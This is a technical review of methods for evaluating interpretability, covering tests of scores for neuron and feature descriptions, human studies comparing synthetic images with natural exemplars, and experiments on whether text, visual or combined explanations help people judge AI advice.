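Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of whether the scores given to descriptions detect when a description is too narrow or too vague. They started with the best available description of a unit and a record of which inputs it fitted. In the missing labels test, they removed about half of those inputs at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until the record included about twice as many, to imitate one that is too vague. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

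They tried 18 scores on units from image and language models. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests, and also in simulations of ideal units. The table gives results on real units for some of the scores.

| Score | Units whose score fell with labels missing | Units whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
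| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC as in *CoSy* | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random inputs only | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation on random inputs, F1, IoU, cosine similarity, and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Correlation fails when researchers use the strongest exemplars for half of the inputs, because it then behaves more like recall.

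Scores fail mainly because units are active on few inputs. In the simulations, every score except recall passed the extra labels test when a unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. For rarely active units, doubling the number of inputs that a description covers changes whether the description applies for only a tiny share of the dataset, so many scores barely change. Training sparse autoencoders encourages rarely active features, so the weak scores are least reliable for the features that researchers now describe most often.

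Real mistakes aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", and got almost identical results. They stress that passing the test is a minimum requirement. In a separate experiment, they used units with known concepts to measure how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on random inputs had the highest result, 0.88. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation on the mixed sample 0.66.

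The better scores take more work to compute. If a feature is active on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no active input about nine times in ten. A tester therefore needs a much larger sample and has to know which inputs in it fit the description. This helps explain why the mixed sample remains popular.

### Changing the unit

None of these tests shows that the network uses the feature. Huang and colleagues tested whether it does by swapping activations between inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", a language model should answer 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

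They applied the method to neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting units and naming capital cities. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answers about as often as swapping random neurons, though descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Swapping neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words changed the answers much more often on every task. The network therefore did contain neurons that affected the answers, but the descriptions mostly failed to identify them.

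Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron had the expected effect. That is weaker evidence against a description than it seems, because a network can have more than one route to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two units, *A* and *B*, both copy the input *X*, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. Someone who tried only this would wrongly conclude that neither unit matters.

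Forcing *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 does change the output from 0 to 1. A tester therefore needs to try several kinds of intervention before concluding that a unit has no effect. Successful interventions are easier to interpret. For example, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" made "Austin" a less likely answer.

### Functions with known answers

Hidden units don't come with correct descriptions to test against, so Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 functions for *FIND* and tested whether programs could describe them. Some functions transform numbers or strings of letters. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by giving a high value to any word associated with plants or, like a polysemantic unit, to any word associated with either of two unrelated subjects.

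Many functions contain a deliberate irregularity. One returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". A program that tries Japan and Mexico but no South American country will miss the exception. The researchers' own agent chose inputs, observed the outputs and revised its hypothesis, much as MAIA does with images. It did better than programs given a fixed set of examples, but the best agent still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour and miss local details.

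The 48% comes from the language models of 2023, and current ones would probably do better. *FIND* may also grade some of the descriptions generously. A language model reads a description and picks which of three input-output pairs it matches, so a random guess is right a third of the time. Given "Returns a country's capital", it would pick the right pair for Germany even though the description omits South America. The test is stricter for numerical functions because the program must write code, which the researchers run and compare with the original function.

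Testing a method on artificial functions can reveal that it fails on simple cases, but success there doesn't show that it will work on trained units, whose behaviour may have no short description.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control uses a network in which there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance.

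The paper proposes an equivalent test for neural networks. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights, then compute

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1),

where *k* is the number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper's experiments test probes rather than descriptions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Much of the information is already in the words, and a random network passes it on, so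 comparing a probe with chance can't show what the network has learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and, as a control, on copies with randomised weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and randomised versions scored about the same. For the smallest, the randomised versions scored worse. In a further control, the researchers replaced the numerical form of each token with new random noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. This also suggests that the language model's high scores didn't come simply from following clues in the marks.

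Descriptions of features in a random network may well be true. A feature might be active only on the word "the", and an accurate description of it would deserve a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in randomised models they stayed simple. A high average score can therefore mean only that the features are easy to describe, not that they show what the model learned in training.

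### A bad feature or a bad description?

A low score may mean that the program described the feature badly, or that the feature responds to a mixture of things that no short phrase would fit. An intruder test helps to distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the description. A judge, either a person or a model, sees four inputs that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed one time in five.

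If judges usually find the intruder but the description scores badly, the exemplars have something recognisable in common and a better description should be possible. If they can't find it, rewriting the description is unlikely to help. The result depends on the choice of intruder. Among dogs in snow, a photograph of a teapot is easy to spot, while a dog on grass tests whether the judge has noticed the snow. A unit that responds to both birds and poles might fail the test even though a short description fits it, because its exemplars don't resemble each other. Chen notes that Paulo and Belrose have likewise scored features without descriptions, so that the result doesn't depend on the program that writes the descriptions.

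*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the September 2026 study in which people described a feature for tree branches, adapted simulation to image models. The researchers divided each photograph into 16 patches and had one model caption every patch. A language model, Gemma, read the captions and activations for five exemplars and described the feature. Using only this description and the captions, Gemma then predicted the activations for the patches of five other exemplars and five random photographs.

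Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions reduced it to about zero in the one setting where the researchers tried this, so the score depends on what the patches show. But they acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score is due to the features, because errors by the captioning model or Gemma would also lower it. The mixed sample also makes vague descriptions hard to detect, and many words in Gemma's descriptions were generic.

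The researchers compared Gemma with 16 people who described two features from images and then predicted the features' activations. Gemma's scores and the people's correlated at 0.62 across 14 images, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma predicted better than the average person for both features, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.51 for branches and 0.88 compared with 0.63 for water. Everyone worked from their own descriptions, so the survey doesn't show how well people could use Gemma's. It suggests that a machine's score may overestimate how well a person would do at the same task.

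The study also compared simulation with scores that use no description. One, the monosemanticity score, measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature. Another measures how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the image model's activations, and it was high in all 27 combinations. Neither correlated strongly with the simulation scores. These comparisons used averages for whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether the scores agree about individual features. But they do mean that the choice of score could change which autoencoder someone picks.

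## Do synthetic pictures tell people more than ordinary examples?

Three studies by overlapping teams have directly compared synthetic images with ordinary examples, and the synthetic images were not more helpful in any of them. Olah and colleagues had argued that synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's activation. If they do, people who study them should predict the unit's behaviour better than people who study ordinary examples.

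### The two-choice task

Borowski and colleagues ran the first study in 2020, on Inception v1. In each trial, a participant studies reference images for one unit, then sees two new photographs and picks the one that activates the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The full version has 18 reference images, nine that activate the unit strongly and nine from the low end of its range. The reference images are either all photographs or all synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. After each choice, the participant learns the right answer.

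This is forward prediction applied to a unit in the middle of a network. Earlier studies had tested only whether people could predict a model's final answer.

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 units. The participants did little better than chance without reference images. The second had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied how many reference images people saw. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

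| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82 | 92 |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72 | 91 |
| One strong, second experiment | 65 | 73 |

Synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, people who chose correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident. In the second experiment, the performance of 10 experts and 13 other participants did not differ significantly, and both groups did better with photographs.

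People tended to do better when they saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones, and three of them said the weak images were important to their decisions. For example, if the strong images show dogs on grass and the weak ones show cars on grass, a viewer can rule out grass as the cause of the strong activation. Adding weak images helped more with photographs than with synthetic images.

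Borowski and colleagues checked whether their experiment might have understated how useful synthetic images are. They had chosen units at random, whereas published examples usually come from units that researchers picked for their clear pictures. But people did only slightly better on hand-picked units, and the difference was not significant. The synthetic images may also have been too extreme, because they activated the units about ten times as strongly as photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation once an image matched the activation of a photograph, but the results had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

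A more serious objection is that example photographs have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Suppose a unit responds to feathers. Its example photographs will mostly show birds, often on branches, and the strongly activating photograph in the test probably will too. A participant could then choose correctly by matching the branches. Borowski and colleagues reply, correctly, that people mainly want to know how networks respond to real photographs. But a correct choice doesn't show that the participant knew which part of the photograph mattered, and synthetic images are supposed to make that part clear.

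### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and others from the same group tested this point in *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They asked people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit's activation. For the feather unit, covering a wing should change the activation much more than covering the branch. Someone who had learned only that the unit responds to pictures of birds on branches could not predict which would have the larger effect.

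If synthetic images isolate the cause of an activation, they should do better than exemplars on this test. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, report that both early studies found synthetic images helpful, but no more so than exemplars. Equal performance on this test weakens the case for synthetic images more than their worse performance on the two-choice task does, because matching the scenery can't explain the equal result.

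### More networks and harder choices

Both early studies left open whether the result was specific to Inception v1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore repeated the two-choice task with 767 units from nine networks. Inception v1 was the smallest, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some networks were trained on about a million photographs, while others were first trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the researchers' checks for inattention and other problems.

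With exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The researchers could compare exemplars with synthetic images for only seven of the nine networks, because they found no sound way to make synthetic images for the two vision transformers. People did better with exemplars for all seven. One of these was a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples, which some researchers had expected to yield much clearer synthetic images. People did significantly better with its synthetic images than with those from an ordinary ResNet, but exemplars were still far more helpful.

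Poor settings probably don't explain the gap. The usual settings suit Inception v1, so the researchers had a program choose new ones for each unit. The program looked for the most varied set of synthetic images that activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph.

Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to predict, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder to predict than those in Inception v1. These findings are relevant to later claims that newer networks are easier to understand.

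A score of 80% may overstate how well people understand these units, because the standard task uses extreme examples. The strongly activating photograph ranks among roughly the top 200 of the 1.3 million in ImageNet's training set, and the other comes from the opposite extreme. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the choice harder for two networks, an ordinary ResNet and one trained on images with text. They kept the same reference images but took the two test photographs from less extreme positions, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. About 13,000 photographs activate a unit more strongly than one at that percentile does.

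This change reduced accuracy with synthetic images almost to chance. Accuracy with exemplars also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers did not test synthetic images at those levels because accuracy with these images was already near chance.

The harder version matters more than the score on the standard task because nearly all the images a network processes are unlike a unit's top 200. Predicting a classifier's behaviour requires knowing how its units respond to ordinary photographs. The standard task also can't identify the units that people understand best, because a unit that was easy with the most extreme photographs did not necessarily stay easy with less extreme ones.

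The harder task would seem unfair if a unit responded to dogs at its highest activations and to something unrelated at lower ones, since examples of dogs could not prepare anyone for the other images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the activations of 15 Inception v1 units tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. That makes a sudden switch less likely but doesn't rule out a gradual change in what the images show. If there is such a change, the fault lies with the summary, because it shows only the top of the range.

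People could also judge their own understanding better with exemplars. Their confident answers were right more often than their unconfident ones for almost every network, whereas with synthetic images this was true for two networks at most. People looking at synthetic images therefore had little way of knowing when to trust their interpretation.

### Replacing the viewer with a similarity score

The 2023 study cost about $12,000, mostly in payments to participants, and covered a tiny fraction of the units in nine networks. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception v1 would have cost about $25,000. Researchers therefore looked for a program that could do the task in place of people. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used an existing measure of how similar two images look, but the measure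 agreed with people only for the early layers of a ResNet.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had more success with a newer measure, DreamSim, whose developers had adjusted it to match people's judgements of similarity. Their Machine Interpretability Score imitates a participant who compares each test photograph with the two sets of reference images. Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the two test photographs. The program averages the similarity *s* between a photograph and all the images in a set. It estimates the probability of a correct choice as

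*p* = *σ*(*α* [(*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)) − (*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻))]),

where *σ* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *α* controls how sharply the probability responds to a difference in similarity. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

Suppose *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.3 to the weak ones, while *q*⁻ has 0.4 and 0.5. The expression in square brackets is (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.4. If *α* is 5, *p* is *σ*(2), or about 0.88. If each photograph were equally similar to both sets, *p* would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

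The researchers set *α* using 5% of the units that people had already tested, then compared the scores with the human results from 2023. The correlation was 0.98 for the averages of whole networks and 0.80 for individual units. Even a perfect score would have reached no more than about 0.82 for individual units, because only about 30 people had judged each one, which left some random error in the human results.

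They then made predictions about units that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores, which they predicted would be easy, and the 42 with the lowest, which they predicted would be hard, from Inception v1 and a ResNet. The average score was 0.99 for the easy units in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hard ones. When 236 people did the task, they were most accurate on the units predicted to be easy, less accurate on randomly chosen units, and least accurate on those predicted to be hard. The correlation between the program's scores and the new human results was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the match with the old results because the researchers made the predictions first.

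Automating the scoring made it possible to cover more than 70 million units from 835 networks. Scoring them with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with Inception v1 the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores.

A unit scores highly when the images that activate it look alike, but that doesn't make it informative. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed a ResNet through training and found that its units' average score was above chance before training began, apparently because many of them responded to colour. The average peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined while the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If they are right, training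 a network to maximise this score might produce mostly colour detectors.

Dreyer and colleagues later proposed measures of how clear a unit's exemplars are and how many distinct things they show. In their user studies, the measures often did better than the participants, and the researchers take this as a sign that a program can be more reliable than people. This helps with sorting units, but a measure that outperforms people will overestimate what people can learn from the same pictures.

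### A reply from better synthetic images

The studies with people tested versions of a 2017 method, so newer synthetic images might do better. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that the problem is the objective, because an image optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible tends to repeat the same pattern everywhere and to contain things that no photograph would. They instead look for an image that produces the same mix of activations as real images.

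Their program starts from about 50 real images. To picture an output class, it uses photographs of that class, and to picture an inner unit, it uses the image patches that activate the unit most. It runs the synthetic image and the real images through the network, then sorts each channel's activations from highest to lowest. It averages the sorted lists for the real images and changes the synthetic image to reduce the squared difference between its list and the average at each rank.

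Suppose a channel that detects eyes has activations of 6, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in a typical real image. In a synthetic image covered with eyes, they might be 5, 5, 5 and 0. The average squared difference is (1 + 16 + 25 + 0)/4 = 10.5, and the program will reduce it by removing the extra eyes. Ordinary activation maximisation doesn't penalise extra eyes. Sorting discards the positions, however, so the comparison doesn't constrain where the eyes go. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL has difficulty with complex scenes and can produce unrealistic structure, as in its picture of a Persian cat.

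For inner units, the program also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. For example, grass often appears behind birds, but it should disappear from the picture if it contributes nothing to the response of a unit that detects beaks.

Fifty-eight volunteers took part in the main study, which had three parts:

1. They saw the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's picture matched it.
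2. They rated how well pictures of inner units matched real patches that strongly activated those units.
3. They saw a picture of a class without its name and described it in their own words.

VITAL came first in all three parts. In the third, the typical description with VITAL was closer in meaning to the class name than with the other methods, by more than 0.2 on a scale where identical texts score 1. This is the most informative of the three results because nothing on the screen revealed the answer, but it covers only output classes, which already have names. The second part, on inner units, was almost certain to favour VITAL because participants judged whether a picture resembled strongly activating patches, and VITAL builds its pictures from the statistics of such patches.

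An appendix reports a better test, in which 42 people did the covering task from 2021 with pictures of four classes and nine inner units. For the inner units, they answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL's pictures, 89% with MACO's and 87% with those from a version of the 2017 recipe. These percentages fit exactly if each person answered three questions per method, which would mean 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126. VITAL's lead of eight answers over MACO is encouraging but could be due to chance.

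Both studies compared VITAL only with other synthetic pictures, even though the covering task comes from a study that had found natural exemplars just as helpful as synthetic ones. There was also no group without pictures, so the 95% doesn't show how much the pictures helped. Görgün and colleagues have shown that people find VITAL's images easier to understand than other synthetic images, but they haven't answered the objection from 2020.

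The researchers compared VITAL's pictures with real images in two automatic tests. The first measured how often CLIP identified a picture's class correctly. For a ResNet, it did so for 67% of VITAL's pictures, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs that the ResNet had classified correctly. CLIP also identified real photographs more often than VITAL's pictures for three of the other four networks. The second test covered 90 inner units and compared how strongly each was activated by the synthetic pictures and by the 50 real images that activated it most. VITAL's pictures activated the unit more strongly in about 56% of comparisons with those real images, and MACO's in 26%.

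The second result shows that synthetic images vary widely in how strongly they activate units. The synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' study activated units about ten times as strongly as photographs did, whereas MACO's images usually activated units less strongly than the best exemplars did.

VITAL also lacks some of the independence from real examples that made synthetic images attractive. It needs exemplars to make a picture, so if a unit responds to something the exemplars don't contain, the picture will probably omit it too. Its weighting might still remove distractions that the exemplars include. To test this, researchers could have two groups do the covering task, one with VITAL's pictures and the other with the patches VITAL started from.

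### Right answers by elimination

The newest test with people, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about the two-choice task because participants can choose correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to. If the reference images that weakly activate the unit show cars and one of the two test photographs contains a car, participants can infer that the other photograph is probably the answer without knowing what the unit detects.

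To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs should carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have had to guess. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet and 53.6% for a vision transformer, both significantly above 50%.

The true baseline is therefore higher than chance and differs between networks. In the 2023 study, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues calculated that the transformer was 27 points above its own baseline and the ResNet 23, which reverses the ranking. Small differences between networks in the earlier results may be meaningless. The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness, because its formula raises the score when *q*⁻ resembles the weakly activating images.

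In one of Borowski and colleagues' conditions, people saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they could not have answered by elimination. They were still correct more often with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (65%).

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tests that have no wrong option to eliminate. In the first, participants study a feature, then click on the part of a new photograph where they expect it to be active. A heatmap estimates the feature's activation at each point in the photograph, and the score depends on how the clicked point ranks among them. A point with average activation scores 50, and the most active point scores 100. In the second, participants describe the feature in words. A program measures how well each description fits the exemplars and how closely different people's descriptions agree.

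The analysis covered 377 participants and sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Scores on the clicking test ranged from 71 to 86. DINOv2 had the lowest score, yet people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other model's. As with the synthetic images in 2023, people's confidence was a poor indicator of how well they had understood.

Every participant saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine exemplars and heatmaps of the active regions together, so the results don't show which of these helped or whether the synthetic image was needed. No 2026 study with human participants seems to have repeated the direct comparison, so the evidence still comes from convolutional networks and older ways of making synthetic images.

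Cost is one reason for the gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends showing people explanations and asking them to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, but notes that such studies are usually expensive. It also warns that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers and obscure to experts in other subjects, or the reverse. Colin and colleagues' clicking test would suit the missing experiment because only the reference images would need to differ between groups, with one group seeing synthetic images, another exemplars, and a third both.

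## Do words and pictures together work better than either alone?

Most studies that directly compare words, pictures and a combination concern a single decision or recommendation, so applying their results to summaries of a unit or a whole model is an inference. Participants see advice from an AI system with an explanation in one of these formats, and researchers record what they decide or think. In the most informative study, people with both formats were less likely to accept wrong advice than people with text alone, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

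### Doctors reading chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge chest X-rays with an AI system's help. All had training in reading X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. For each image, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Each person judged 80 images: 20 with the suggestion alone, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

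All four versions used the same image classifier. A language component trained on radiologists' reports wrote the text. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which is a different standard from faithfulness.

Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the suggestion was wrong, people with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people with both formats, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with only a saliency map. The quality of the explanation also mattered, so the researchers divided the explanations into a more correct and a less correct half.

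| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion, more correct explanation | People with text alone were 10.1% more likely to accept the suggestion than people with no explanation |
| Right suggestion, less correct explanation | Accuracy with text alone was 5.7 points higher than with both formats and 6.6 points higher than with saliency maps |
| Right suggestion with a more correct explanation, or wrong suggestion with a less correct one | Accuracy with both formats was 7.1 points higher than with text alone, 4.5 higher than with saliency maps and 6.3 higher than with no explanation |

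The first two results probably have the same cause, which is that people agreed with the system more often when they had text alone (67.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% on average in the other conditions). Extra agreement helps when the suggestion is right and harms when it is wrong. A loss of 7.3 points on the 30% of images with wrong suggestions amounts to only about 2 points overall, which a small gain on the other 70% can cancel.

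The third result is the best evidence for combining the formats. It covers both right and wrong suggestions, so people could not easily have produced it just by agreeing more often or less often. They seem to have used the explanations to tell good advice from bad. The gain remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, although some of their other results did not. Its size is less certain, because the paper gives the improvement over no explanation as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another.

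Combining words and pictures could also mislead people. When a right suggestion came with a poor explanation, or a wrong one with a good explanation, people with both formats were 3.9 points less accurate than people with no explanation, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). A doctor can't know in advance which case applies. The overall average might be somewhat better in a clinic than in the study, because wrong suggestions usually come with worse explanations, whereas Kayser and colleagues deliberately chose images with an even spread of explanation quality.

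Participants' preferences were a poor guide to these results. On average, they ranked text first, the combination second, no explanation third and saliency maps last. They also judged the version with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate than the version with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### A study in which the combination did not reduce over-reliance

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, ran a similar comparison with 95 people, about half of them trained tutors. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave them a verdict, which was right 80% of the time, along with a written explanation, highlights on the relevant words in the praise, both or neither. Like saliency maps, highlights show where the evidence is, though they are not pictures.

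When GPT-4's verdict was wrong, people gave the same wrong answer 71% of the time with the verdict alone, 72% with highlights, 77% with text and 78% with both. The effect of text was statistically significant, and adding highlights did not reduce it. These percentages are rough because each person saw only four wrong verdicts per condition. People also made the same mistakes about 53% of the time without AI help, so not every shared error shows reliance on GPT-4. Neither type of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy.

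### When the advice is always right

In Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju's *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (2022), 375 people rated the credibility of four online claims on a scale from 1 to 100. A rating was correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale. Five groups received an automated assessment in different formats, and a sixth group had no assistance. The assessment gave the probability that the claim was true, the number of articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources.

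| Format | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

Text and speech were more effective than charts, and adding either to the charts improved people's ratings. But the combinations were not significantly better than text or speech alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from the words.

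The assessment was always right, so someone who copied it without thinking would have scored perfectly. A format that encourages over-reliance would therefore look like a success in this study, whereas Kayser and colleagues could detect the harm because some of the suggestions in their study were wrong. The text and speech also stated the verdict, for example that the system believed the claim to be "somewhat credible", while people with charts had to work it out from a percentage. The sixth group received no assessment, so its low score reflects the lack of advice as well as the lack of an explanation.

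### Understanding and preference

Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, tested understanding more directly, using explanations of how long a news article would take to read. People without technical expertise preferred visual explanations but did better with text. They understood a hybrid of the two better than the visual explanation alone. This is among the most favourable results for combining formats, but text alone also did better than the visual explanation, so the improvement may have come from the words rather than the combination.

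A later study of health advice measured only opinions. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023) recruited 262 people who had experienced chronic pain. Participants described a recent episode in an app, which recommended material on topics such as mindfulness or managing activity and explained each recommendation. Some people first saw the explanation as text, and others saw it as a chart of the themes in what they had entered. Everyone then saw both formats together.

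Of the people who started with the chart, 83.7% preferred the combination, as did 73.7% of those who started with the text. People tended to find the text detailed but less engaging, and the chart quick to read but lacking in depth. However, they always saw the combination second, so practice with the app or the appeal of something new may have influenced their answers.

The same people also rated trust, transparency, persuasiveness, satisfaction and usefulness. After a correction for multiple tests, only usefulness was significantly higher for the combination. The journal version, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), reports significant increases in all five ratings among 262 participants. Only the increase in usefulness was significant in both analyses, so the other gains are doubtful. People who enjoy demanding thinking rated the combination about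 4 points out of 100 lower than the single format on trust, transparency and usefulness, but most of them preferred the combination.

Preferences also depend on the kind of picture. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed 455 online workers pairs of explanations for a classifier's decision and asked which was better. One method showed similar examples from the training data, and the others marked or isolated parts of the input. The table shows how often people chose the examples when offered them, and how often they chose the most popular alternative.

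| Input | Similar training examples | Most popular alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 89.6% | 50.8% |
| Audio | 70.9% | 48.1% |
| Heart signals | 84.8% | 42.0% |
| Short texts | 43.7% | 70.4% |

For short texts, people preferred LIME, which coloured individual words according to the sentiment they suggested. The study didn't test written explanations or combinations of explanations, so it can't show whether words help. But it suggests that Kayser and colleagues paired their text with a type of picture that people don't much like, and that pairing text with similar examples might produce different results.

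Jeyakumar and colleagues also suggest why people disliked the saliency maps. A map might mark the sky as the main reason for the answer "airplane", while viewers expect it to mark the plane. If the classifier does rely on the sky, that map is a more faithful explanation than one that marks the plane.

A newer study, *Visual or Textual* (Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026), compared visual and text explanations in a system that recommends educational videos. Of the 54 people who tried both, 46 preferred the visual version, six preferred text and two wanted a mixture, which the study did not offer. Average trust was 5.64 out of 7 for the visual version and 5.28 for text, and average satisfaction was 4.21 out of 5 for the visual version and 4.01 for text. Ratings of control and transparency did not differ significantly.

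This seems to contradict the doctors' preference for text, but the material was different. The explanations were mainly similarity scores between a video's key phrases and the concepts a student had not understood. Colours and bars suit such numbers, while the text version had to list them in repetitive sentences. The researchers conclude that the visual version encouraged *appropriate* trust, meaning trust in good recommendations but not bad ones. However, they measured trust with a questionnaire and did not test whether people rejected bad recommendations.

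They also examined ten personal characteristics. Visual explanations increased trust and satisfaction among people with average or high conscientiousness, but not low. People who usually decide by intuition trusted both formats about equally. Enjoyment of demanding thinking made no difference, unlike in the health study. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* reports that openness and experience influenced which formats helped people in a geography-guessing task. The characteristics that matter vary from study to study, so designers have little basis for matching formats to personalities.

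### Which comparisons are missing

The table shows which formats each study included and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Words alone | Pictures alone | Both | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | accuracy, reliance, preference |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | highlights | with highlights | accuracy, reliance |
| Robbemond and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | accuracy with correct advice, trust |
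| Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert | yes | yes | yes | understanding, preference |
| Szymanski and colleagues | yes | yes | always second | preference, ratings |
| Jeyakumar and colleagues | no | yes | no | preference |
| Ul Ain and colleagues | yes | yes | no | preference, ratings |

The first three studies measured accuracy on the task, such as deciding whether a patient has pneumonia, rather than how well people could predict the AI system's output (forward prediction). Kayser and colleagues considered forward prediction the closest measure of whether people understand a model, but thought it poorly suited to radiology because the predictions are so nuanced.

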